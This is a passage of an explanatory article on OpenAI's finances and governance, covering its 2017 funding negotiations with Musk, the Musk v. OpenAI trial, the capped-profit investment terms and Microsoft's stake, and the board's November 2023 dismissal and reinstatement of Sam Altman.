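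OpenAI later wrote that everyone involved had understood in 2017 that it needed "billions of dollars per year". The founders' estimates from that year were lower, since Sutskever's $10 billion was a total for hardware rather than an annual cost. It was Musk who wrote, in December 2018, that the lab needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". By then he had left the board and said OpenAI had no chance of staying relevant without a dramatic change. However, the founders were right that costs would rise, and OpenAI's cloud bill nearly quadrupled within a year of Sutskever's warning.

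### The options they discussed

Musk had doubts about the nonprofit from the start. In November 2015 he suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it, and by July 2017 he was telling Brockman that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. That August, OpenAI's system beat top human players at one-on-one Dota, and Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the lab's next step.

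They spent about six weeks negotiating a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be chief executive, with 50–60% of the equity and initial control of the board. He expected his influence to fall to about 25% as the board grew to as many as 16 members. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the new company. Five days later Sutskever and Brockman told him that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk ended the talks and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

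Sutskever and Brockman had reasons besides compute for wanting a company. In the same letter, they admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return within two or three years drive their decisions. A company could also offer employees shares, and Brockman told Musk a few months later that OpenAI was losing people almost entirely over pay.

The lab could also have kept fundraising. In October, Musk had Shivon Zilis, his liaison to the lab, ask the two men to commit to the nonprofit. They would have had to give him two more board seats, agree to stay for some time and promise in writing not to solicit staff. They considered this but never agreed. In his November notes, Brockman ranked a public benefit corporation with suitable controls first, a nonprofit with "lots of funding" second, and leaving to start something else third.

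Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, which would have given OpenAI a budget of $1 billion right away. OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla. Brockman and Sutskever also feared that Musk would build a competitor there whatever they did.

In January 2018 the founders considered keeping the nonprofit and raising $10 billion by selling a new cryptocurrency to the public, which would involve a for-profit subsidiary. According to OpenAI, Musk agreed at first. By the end of the month he had rejected the idea, warning of "a massive loss of credibility", and the other founders no longer liked it either. Musk left the board in February. Altman was already working on a way to raise money without a public offering, and in 2019 OpenAI set up a company that offered investors capped returns.

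### Whether donors could have paid

Musk was sure that donations could not cover the $10 billion. Brockman's notes record him saying that potential donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the figure, and that Bill Gates had not even stopped by the office. He also complained that he had supplied 70% of the cash himself. Other donors gave roughly $95 million in total, most of it from 2018 onward, so Musk underestimated them, but their donations still fell far short of $10 billion.

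The shortfall is weaker evidence of the limits of donations than OpenAI's account implies. The lab sought $100 million in 2018 and raised half of it, mostly from a handful of rich technologists and their foundations. Its tax return shows no spending on fundraising, which suggests that the founders asked for the money themselves. Brockman reported in January 2018 that people he and Sutskever had convinced about AGI had an "appetite for donations" and a "very large appetite for investments". This is good evidence that investors would put in more than donors, but it does not establish how much donors would have given to a longer and better-organized campaign.

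The largest philanthropic gifts are large enough to cover what the founders thought they needed. Michael Bloomberg gave $1.8 billion to Johns Hopkins University in 2018, twelve times Brockman's upper bound for OpenAI's needs that year. In 2006 Warren Buffett pledged shares then worth about $31 billion to the Gates Foundation, three times the $10 billion that OpenAI expected to need in total. But Bloomberg was giving to his old university and Buffett to a foundation run by friends. A new lab with a speculative forecast could hardly count on a gift like that.

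Musk could have changed this, because he had promised to cover any shortfall. OpenAI says that he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars, and Brockman asked in his notes why Musk would not cover the shortfall if he really thought AGI would arrive first and change everything. OpenAI had no shareholders in 2017, but Musk, its main funder, still asked for control. He withheld his money during the negotiations, and Hoffman had to cover salaries. A nonprofit that depends on one rich donor is exposed to much the same pressure as a company that depends on one investor, because the donor or investor can threaten to stop paying.

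The founders therefore had good reason to doubt that donations would suffice, but they had not shown that donations would fall short. Gifts might well have sustained a lab of OpenAI's 2018 size, but competing with Google would have taken much more money. DeepMind, one of Google's AI labs, spent $442 million in 2017, more than three times what OpenAI's donors gave through 2021.

### Musk v. OpenAI

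Musk first sued in March 2024 and refiled in federal court a few months later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026). By then he owned a competing lab, xAI, and in 2025 he also bid for the nonprofit's assets. He made two main claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman:

- Breach of charitable trust. When people give money for a charitable purpose, those who hold it must use it for that purpose. Musk argued that he had given $38 million to sustain a research lab that would develop AI for humanity's benefit, and that the defendants had used it improperly.
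- Unjust enrichment. The law can make people give up a gain that they have no right to keep. Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity".

Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. He wanted the court to undo OpenAI's shift away from its nonprofit structure. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) puts the money at stake at $150 billion.

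Musk's lawyers relied partly on Brockman's private notes. In November 2017 Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" ("b-corp" was the founders' term for a public benefit corporation). He added that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. OpenAI responded by publishing longer extracts, and said the two men had been considering Musk's demand for a commitment and refused it because they did not want to make a promise they might break.

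OpenAI also published notes of a September 2017 call in which Musk talked about moving from a nonprofit to something "essentially philanthropic" that was legally a company. The notes make it hard to argue that he opposed any for-profit at all. But he had been negotiating over a company that he would initially control, and agreeing to that would not mean agreeing to the one OpenAI later built. The notes also don't settle the legal question of whether his gifts came with a binding condition.

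OpenAI's lawyers argued that there was no binding agreement to stay purely nonprofit, and that the lab had to change because advanced AI requires billions for computing, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026). They added that Musk had "unclean hands", meaning his own misconduct should bar his claims, because he had tried to hire OpenAI's employees for a rival business. They also said he had sued too late.

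### The verdict and the appeal

The trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. On 18 May, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had missed the deadline to sue. Their verdict was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have decided otherwise, but she accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims.

International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cutoff dates for the different claims as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, and jurors found that any harm to Musk had come earlier. OpenAI had announced its for-profit company in March 2019. OpenAI says it sent Musk the announcement in advance, and that he asked only for a clear statement that he had no financial interest in the company.

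Because jurors found that Musk had sued too late, they did not have to decide whether OpenAI held his money in trust for a particular purpose, or whether Altman and Brockman had violated that trust. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they also did not reach the accusation against Microsoft or the argument about unclean hands. OpenAI therefore won without having to prove that donations could not have funded its mission, and the court did not hold that a charity may build a for-profit company of this kind with donors' money.

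Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California. The appeal would be difficult because the judge noted that whether the time limit had run out was a question of fact, and appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her as saying that there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". It is unclear whether Musk has filed his appeal. The Ninth Circuit appeal that the press reported in July 2026 came from xAI, in a separate suit over data center trade secrets.

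## OpenAI's capped-profit company, 2019 to 2023

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. About 100 people worked there, most of OpenAI's staff. The company had no products to sell, and OpenAI said it hoped to work out how to make a return only once it had created safe AGI.

### How the nonprofit controlled the company

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, a business with two classes of partner. A general partner runs the business. Limited partners contribute money or work and share in the profits, but they normally have no say in management. The nonprofit arranged to be in charge through a chain of entities, which Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity’s Subsidiaries*, trace as follows:

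1. OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit, with its board of directors.
2. OpenAI GP LLC, which the nonprofit wholly owned.
3. OpenAI LP, which OpenAI GP LLC ran as general partner. Investors and employees were limited partners with capped interests.
4. A further company, OpenAI Global, LLC, in which OpenAI LP held the majority and Microsoft a minority. OpenAI GP LLC managed this one too.

The nonprofit controlled the business through a subsidiary that served as general partner and manager, so it didn't need to own most of the business. Aprill and colleagues infer from a disclosure in the nonprofit's tax return that the nonprofit's interest in the company at the bottom of the chain was 50% or less.

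Tax law gave OpenAI another reason to keep control. A charity that partners with investors to do its work can endanger its tax exemption. In a case about a Texas hospital group, a federal appeals court wrote that it would presume such a partnership mainly serves the charity's purpose if the charity keeps control.

OpenAI also allowed only a minority of its directors to hold a financial stake in the partnership. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts. The rule covered only equity. Sutskever told Stanford eCorner in 2023 that Altman held no equity, although the other founders did. The rule as announced would therefore have let Altman, the chief executive, vote on payments to the company's investors and staff.

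### The clause that put the mission first

Investors and employees signed documents that opened with a large purple box. The text in the box said that the general partner's duty to OpenAI's mission and charter took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and that the partnership might never make one. It also allowed the general partner to reinvest any or all of the company's cash in research without owing the limited partners anything.

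These terms set a maximum return but no minimum. Sutskever's comparison with a bond is right about the maximum, since he expected OpenAI to become a nonprofit again after it had paid everyone in full. But bondholders can sue if the borrower misses a repayment date, while OpenAI's investors had no such date and little ground for complaint as long as the company kept spending its cash on research.

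The operating agreement of the company in which Microsoft invested put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit, which was unusual enough that outsiders doubted it. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat for *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* that managers must by default put profit first. He did not think Microsoft would have waived that duty. *Not For Private Gain* quotes the clause and notes that OpenAI created the duty to its mission by contract. This is a weaker basis than charity law because the parties to a contract can agree to change it. OpenAI had said from the start that it might update the structure as the world changed.

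### What a cap does to an investor's bet

Suppose an investor puts in a sum I with a cap of c times that sum, and would have received R without any cap. The payout rule is:

investor receives the smaller of R and c × I; the nonprofit receives whatever is left of R

OpenAI capped returns for its first round of investors at 100 times their investment. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. The nonprofit would get anything the stake earned beyond that, so it would receive $2 billion if the stake earned $3 billion and nothing if it earned $400 million. The University of Michigan, one of these early investors, put in $20 million. Ground News' *Michigan’s $20 Million OpenAI Bet Becomes A $2 Billion Jackpot* describes court documents that list $2 billion as the stake's "target redemption amount", OpenAI's term for the most a holder could receive.

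A cap reduces investors' returns only in very good outcomes, but those outcomes are the reason to back a long shot. Suppose an investment has a 2% chance of returning 1,000 times the stake and otherwise returns nothing. On average, it returns 20 times the stake (0.02 × 1,000). A 100-fold cap reduces that to twice the stake (0.02 × 100). The table extends this to other caps and chances of success.

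| Illustration: average payout per dollar invested | 2% chance of success | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap (success returns 1,000-fold) | $20 | $100 | $500 |
| 100-fold cap | $2 | $10 | $50 |
| 20-fold cap | $0.40 | $2 | $10 |
| 7-fold cap | $0.14 | $0.70 | $3.50 |

An investor loses money on average wherever the figure is below $1. In this all-or-nothing case, breaking even requires at least a 1 in c chance of success, which is 1% for a 100-fold cap and 14% for a 7-fold cap. Real investors want to do better than break even because they have to wait for their money. With a 100-fold cap, a 2% chance of success would double their money on average. Over ten years, that is a return of about 7% a year, which is low for an investment with a 98% chance of losing everything.

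The table also shows why OpenAI planned to lower the cap over time. As the company made progress, its success would look more likely, and investors could accept a smaller multiple. Sutskever described the same pattern for employees, with higher caps for those who joined earlier. OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap separately. Altman said in 2021 that caps for new investments were in "single digits now", according to a second-hand report in the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

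### What Microsoft paid and what it got

Microsoft had turned OpenAI down when OpenAI was purely a nonprofit. In August 2017, Microsoft's cloud executives considered supplying the computing for OpenAI's Dota 2 project. One of them, Jason Zander, told chief executive Satya Nadella that the cost made the deal a "non-starter", according to emails that GeekWire quotes. Zander saw some publicity value in the deal but would not take a large loss for it, and OpenAI went to Google instead.

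Once OpenAI could offer a return, Microsoft invested three times. It pledged $1 billion in 2019, invested again in 2021 and confirmed a third investment in January 2023. *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI* (Bass, 2023) put the third at $10 billion. Microsoft never announced how much it invested in 2021, but documents seen by Fortune (2023) show that it had put in $3 billion before the 2023 investment, which implies about $2 billion in 2021. Its total was $13 billion, nearly a hundred times what donors had given in cash.

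The documents also set out who would be paid first once OpenAI made a profit. A group of investors called "first close partners" would get back the sums they had put in. Microsoft would then receive 75% of profits until it had recovered its own investment. OpenAI would have to earn about $17 billion in profit to return $13 billion at that rate. It expected to lose more than $508 million in 2022, on costs of about $544.5 million, so any payment looked distant.

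Fortune (2023) also cited a report by the news site Semafor that Microsoft would hold 49% after recovering its investment, with other investors holding another 49% and the nonprofit 2%. All these shares were subject to caps. Microsoft could receive up to $92 billion, about seven times its investment, which fits Altman's "single digits" remark. Venture capital firms that were buying employees' shares at the time could receive up to $150 billion in total. Their money went to the employees who sold, so OpenAI couldn't spend it on compute.

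*Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, shown at the Musk trial, gave $92 billion as the company's target redemption amount. When Musk's lawyer called this "not bad", Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella replied that the lawyer should write "92, or zero or negative".

Equity was only part of what Microsoft bought. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reports that Nadella called access to OpenAI's technology central to Microsoft's willingness to invest. Over the three deals the company obtained:

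- an exclusive license to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI kept the right to sell its own
- payments from OpenAI for the use of its cloud service, Azure
- the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and later one for every ten OpenAI employees
- the right to take part in "major decisions" that affected its commercial use of the technology

Some of the $13 billion therefore paid for a license, which a nonprofit can sell without having shareholders. It is hard to tell how much Microsoft would have paid for the license alone. The right to take part in major decisions also gave Microsoft limited control, but it had no vote on the nonprofit's board.

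### The exclusion of AGI

OpenAI's deal with Microsoft excluded AGI, potentially OpenAI's most valuable product. OpenAI wrote on its website in 2023 that the nonprofit's board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms covered only technology from before that point. If the board had declared AGI, Microsoft would have kept its capped claim on profits but lost its right to the newest systems.

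Reports of the trial differ on how long this exclusion lasted. Luciano-Adams writes that Musk's lawyer described the 2023 agreement as giving Microsoft access to AGI too. Piedmont Exedra reports that the initial agreements gave Microsoft no interest in technology after AGI, and that the 2025 restructuring added one. The later date seems more likely, since OpenAI was still publishing the exclusion in November 2023.

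The exclusion depended on six directors being willing to apply a vague definition against their largest investor. Casey saw no legal obstacle to leaving the decision to a board, but thought it could lead to a "big dispute". Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* covers a later report suggesting that the two companies had agreed on a financial test. Such a test is easier to apply, but it would weaken the exclusion as a safeguard for the mission, because Microsoft would keep its access until OpenAI had earned a great deal of money, however capable the systems had become.

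### Caps that rose every year

In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that investors' caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI did not announce. The Microsoft memo shown in court confirmed it, at least for Microsoft, and showed that the $92 billion would also rise with inflation. The increases would continue until Microsoft had received its target.

Four annual increases of 20% would have raised Microsoft's maximum from $92 billion to about $191 billion, before inflation. If the same rule applied to the first investors, their 100-fold cap would have passed 1,000-fold at the thirteenth increase.

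Investors had a reasonable case for some increase in the cap, because OpenAI could postpone payments indefinitely and a fixed cap is worth less the longer investors wait. But 20% a year is well above the ordinary interest rates that would compensate them for the delay, and the extra money would have come out of the nonprofit's share.

At the trial, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that OpenAI would have to make $275 billion to pay everyone their target amounts under the 2023 terms. The nonprofit's own target was $6.08 billion, a little over 2% of the total. Anything beyond $275 billion would have gone to the nonprofit, so it would have received most of the money only if OpenAI had been extremely successful.

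Suppose OpenAI eventually paid out $1 trillion, with no inflation and no investment after 2023. With fixed caps, investors and staff would receive $269 billion and the nonprofit $731 billion. If the caps had first risen by 20% four times, investors and staff would receive about $558 billion and the nonprofit $442 billion. If OpenAI paid out only $100 billion, the nonprofit would get around $2 billion with or without those increases, assuming it received about 2%, as Semafor reported.

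Microsoft's target was 15 times as high as the nonprofit's, and Schizer asked whether its contribution was really 15 times as important. The gap is easier to defend given that Microsoft had put in more than 200 times the $60.8 million at which the agreement valued the nonprofit's intellectual property, and that the nonprofit's cap was 100-fold while Microsoft's was sevenfold. The $60.8 million valuation matters more. The nonprofit had spent about $91 million between 2016 and 2018, so the agreement priced its research at less than it had cost, and that price determined how much the nonprofit would receive before the other investors reached their caps.

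### Whether a 100-fold cap is a limit at all

Critics said in 2019 that the first-round cap, set at 100 times the investment, was too high to matter. TechCrunch wrote that the structure might be "limited" in name only, and suggested that a multiple of 10 or 20 might have achieved many of the same goals. A speaker on Chicago Booth's podcast episode *Profit or Purpose* called a hundredfold return "almost infinite". Very few investments return that much, so a 100-fold cap would almost never reduce what an investor receives.

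OpenAI designed the cap for the remaining outcomes. It expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude" more value than it owed to investors and staff, so the cap would leave nearly all the gains with the nonprofit. Most critics did not believe this forecast. The machine learning researcher Alex Irpan wrote at the time, in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, that they understood the argument but suspected OpenAI did not believe it either and simply needed money.

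The suggestion of a 10-fold cap is harder to assess. In the illustration above, investors would have accepted that cap only if they thought success was at least 10% likely, and few people in 2019 gave a small lab with no products a 10% chance of building AGI. But Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation might have accepted worse terms than a venture fund.

The company's later growth supports OpenAI's side of the argument. By 2026 investors valued it at $852 billion, and Ground News reports that Michigan's stake could be worth far more than its $2 billion target if OpenAI listed its shares. A 100-fold cap would therefore have limited at least one investor's return within about seven years, but the recapitalization had removed the caps by then.

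That also bears out a different worry that Irpan recorded in March 2019. Some critics asked what would stop OpenAI from later raising the cap from 100-fold to 1,000-fold. Investors lose nothing by accepting a cap while the company is small, but they have the most reason to press for its removal once the company is valuable and needs more of their money.

### Two other ways to limit returns

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that an AI company promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. The amount would depend on how the company's annual profits compare with gross world product, the output of the whole world economy. The company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

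"The Windfall Clause" gives the example of a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when gross world product is assumed to be $268 trillion. The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2.412 trillion (about $24 billion), and 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488 billion, just under 10% of its profits.

This would deter investors much less than OpenAI's cap did. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that the promise would cost a company with a 1% chance of ever earning such profits about $650 million in present value, around 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They use the low expected cost to argue that directors may lawfully agree to the clause, since courts judge a decision by what directors knew when they made it. They compare the clause to stock options, which can cost a company little when it grants them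 and be worth billions later.

With the clause, the public would also receive less. Under OpenAI's 2023 terms, investors' claims ended after $275 billion in total, apart from the annual increases. The company in the 2060 example could keep almost that much every year before it owed anything, and its shareholders would also keep about 90% of any profits above that. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause so that a company could always gain by earning more, because otherwise it would have a stronger motive to evade it. OpenAI's cap gave investors that motive, because beyond a certain point they had nothing more to gain.

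Companies could also evade a windfall clause. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about contractual loopholes and creative accounting, and accept that taxation may be preferable overall. But individual companies can adopt the clause without waiting for a political majority, and the money can cross borders.

In the United Kingdom, a community interest company can pay dividends to shareholders, but the law caps total dividends at 35% of the profits available for distribution. An "asset lock" also bars the company from transferring assets for less than their market value, except for the community's benefit or to another body with the same restriction, and if the company closes, any surplus must go to such a body (ICAEW, *Community interest companies*). Shareholders therefore can't get around the dividend limit by winding up the company and dividing what is left.

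Unlike OpenAI's cap, the 35% limit does not depend on the sum invested, and shareholders can keep receiving payments under it indefinitely. In the earlier illustration, if the 1,000-fold return came entirely from distributable profits, shareholders could receive 350 times their stake, which would make their average return 7 times. Those terms are better than the ones OpenAI's first-round investors got, but the community would receive only 65% of the 1,000-fold return, whereas a 100-fold cap would leave 90% of it to the nonprofit.

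The British rules once included a cap closer to OpenAI's. Until October 2014, the annual dividend on a share could not exceed 20% of the amount paid for it. According to the regulator's announcement, *New dividend and performance related interest caps now in place* (2014), the government abolished this cap because it was complex, stopped shareholders from sharing in a company's success and discouraged investment. The government kept the 35% limit. It had to make the change in public, with the approval of both houses of Parliament, whereas OpenAI agreed to its 20% annual increases privately and the public learned of them from the press.

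## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman, November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, on which no investor had a vote, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had removed him gave up their seats.

### The board and its reasons

The board had six members. Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman worked at OpenAI, where Brockman was both the board's chair and the company's president. The three outside members were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever and the three outside members formed a majority, which could replace the company's management because the nonprofit owned the general partner that ran the business.

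In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the board to do its job. It gave no examples. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chair, but expected him to stay at the company.

Most of the examples became public years later, as sworn evidence in Musk's lawsuit. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year collecting evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). He had thought it impossible to remove Altman until several directors left and Altman's friends no longer had a majority on the board. Sutskever then wrote the outside directors a 52-page memo, using screenshots and other material that Murati had given him (The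 Verge, 2026).

Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes a deposition in which McCauley confirmed that six complaints about Altman had contributed to the decision:

- He dragged his feet over adding independent directors, including an AI safety expert.
- He claimed that the company's safety board, which reviewed new models, had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
- He did not disclose that OpenAI had released a test of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's review.
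- He did not tell the directors before OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- He misreported McCauley as saying that Toner should obviously leave the board.
- He misreported the legal department as saying that GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review.

Altman told the jury that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to California Insider. The jury decided the case on Musk's delay in suing, so it did not have to settle whose account was right.

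The directors found out some important things by chance. Toner testified that she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to The Verge's live updates from the trial. At a dinner, other founders and investors asked D'Angelo about OpenAI's startup fund, and his questions to the company revealed that Altman owned it. Altman had been serving as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Toner also said that Altman and Brockman had looked for an excuse to remove D'Angelo in April 2023, after D'Angelo became more active in overseeing the company.

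### Four days in November

Brockman resigned on the day of the dismissal, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) lists three more people who left that evening, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, did not know the dismissal was coming. He testified that a director should have contacted him first because Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner", Courthouse News reports. Within 24 hours, Microsoft had completed the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and much of OpenAI's staff, according to The American Bazaar.

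OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would collapse without Altman, and that its collapse would be contrary to the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. The directors also discussed merging with Anthropic and making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. Toner told the court this was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options" (Lopatto, 2026). Sutskever opposed the merger and said the talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

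The board then replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, another interim chief executive, and Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman. On 20 November, Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported that Sutskever, who had joined a staff revolt, "deeply regrets" his role and was threatening to quit unless the board resigned. According to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, over 750 employees threatened in a letter to resign and join Microsoft.

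The board gave in on 21 November and Altman returned as chief executive, though he did not regain his board seat until March 2024. D'Angelo stayed on the board alongside two new directors: Bret Taylor, a technology executive who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

Microsoft had no seat on the old board, but it had a say in who would join the new one. GeekWire describes a text thread in which Nadella and two other Microsoft executives discussed candidates with Altman. One of the executives, Kevin Scott, answered "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Nadella acknowledged discussing 14 possible directors with colleagues. They vetoed at least two, and one of the 14 later joined the board. Nadella described Microsoft's input as suggestions.

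### How a board with full legal control lost

The board had legal control, meaning the right to choose who ran the company, but not practical control, because it could not get employees, suppliers and investors to carry on under the person it chose. The directors reversed the dismissal themselves, without being outvoted or overruled in court, when the company seemed about to lose nearly all its staff.

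Microsoft's offer of jobs made the staff's threat believable. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing and held a license to sell products based on its technology, so employees who moved there could have kept using much of what they had built. This weakens the argument that Sutskever attributed to Toner. Letting OpenAI collapse might serve the mission if the work stopped or moved somewhere safer, but most of it would probably have continued at Microsoft, without a nonprofit in charge.

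The employees also had a lot of money at stake. Investors were negotiating to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to Fortune (2023). Staff held "profit participation units", which were claims on OpenAI's profits, and SemiAnalysis wrote that the sale would have made each key employee's units worth more than $10 million.

The board was asking staff to accept the outcome that was worst for them financially. If it kept Altman out, buyers might lower their price or withdraw, leaving an employee who had $10 million in units with an investment that was hard to sell. If Altman returned, the sale could go ahead. If everyone moved to Microsoft, the employee could hope that Microsoft would pay for the lost units.

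Microsoft's alternative to Altman's return was expensive. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, estimated that paying OpenAI's employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested shares. Even the lower figure was nearly twice the $13 billion that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, so Microsoft had good reason to prefer his return. The board could have tested whether Microsoft would pay, but if Microsoft had, OpenAI would have lost most of its staff.

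OpenAI's other investors had much less influence than Microsoft. Fortune noted that their leverage came mostly through employees. The firms negotiating to buy the staff's shares could decline to buy them if Altman did not return.

It is hard to tell how much the money mattered to employees compared with loyalty to Altman or anger at an unexplained decision. Sutskever's stake was worth about $4 billion, and he voted for the dismissal anyway. He testified that he had not worried about losing his equity, and that he changed sides because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed".

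### Was it the money or the board's own mistakes?

On 22 November Fortune (2023) wrote that it "looks like the money won". On this view, any nonprofit board will lose a serious dispute if its company depends on investors' capital, because investors and employees can leave and the directors have nothing to offer them. Nadella's reported remark that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them" supports this view. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director close to Musk, told the court she found the remark "terrifying".

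Critics of the board reply that it caused its own defeat. Their main evidence is a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, investigating fully or letting Altman respond. It also found that they had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company.

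WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman, and found that the board's public statement had described its reasons accurately. It also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Four of McCauley's six complaints involve safety reviews or safety expertise, but they are compatible with this finding if the directors objected to being misled about the reviews rather than to the danger of any particular model.

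The firm concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This supports the directors' legal power to dismiss him but leaves open whether they used it wisely.

The review warrants caution because OpenAI published only a summary, and the committee that commissioned it answered to the board that had taken over when Altman returned. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial, and recalled that Taylor himself had raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict. Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) reports that, after the review, Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

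The criticisms of the process are better supported, because the directors' own testimony confirms them. Toner confirmed that the board had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side, looked at their personnel files or consulted any investor. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had believed what Murati told him and had not thought to check it with the other people named in his memo. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

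The directors did have some reason for secrecy before the dismissal, however. Sutskever had kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to make the discussions disappear. Advance notice would also have given Microsoft and Altman more time to organize. But once Altman was out, the directors had less reason to stay silent, and Nadella testified that they never gave him a clear explanation. They might have shared some of their examples with employees, who were being asked to risk a great deal on the directors' judgment.

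Murati and Sutskever offer the best test of the two explanations, because both helped build the case against Altman and then supported his return. Murati testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", so better preparation might have kept her support. She had not changed her mind about Altman. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her as saying that he told one person one thing and another person the opposite. Sutskever said he reversed because of the threat to the company, which fits better with the view that the board lost because OpenAI depended on capital.

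Better preparation would probably have slowed the revolt and might have prevented it. An interim chief executive who stood by the board and a credible explanation for the dismissal would have given employees some reason to wait. But Microsoft could still have hired them, and their share sale would still have been at risk. The episode therefore suggests that a board in this position can lose within days if it makes mistakes that a less dependent organization might survive. It is much weaker evidence that every nonprofit board must lose.

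### What a board without shareholders needs

Piedmont Exedra reports that David Schizer, the law professor who testified for Musk, called choosing and evaluating the chief executive a particularly important part of a nonprofit board's job. He said a board may dismiss a chief executive who does not advance the mission. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely claimed that none was required. Schizer said a board could not accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe, and that it also needed complete and reliable information from its chief executive.

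Schizer was a paid witness and took the facts as Musk's lawyer presented them. His testimony supports the board's right to act, but it doesn't explain how a board can keep such a decision from being reversed. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* comes closer to explaining this with its argument about employees and suppliers whom a company cannot replace. An ordinary company can face a walkout too, but its board may have large shareholders who back it and can put in more money. At OpenAI, Microsoft and the employees had billions at stake and wanted Altman back, while the three outside directors had no equity and no large shareholders backing them.

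The 2023 board lacked several things that would have helped:

- Its own sources of information. The directors depended on Altman and on executives who reported to him.
- Its own staff. An independent investigator could have interviewed the people named in Sutskever's memo before the vote.
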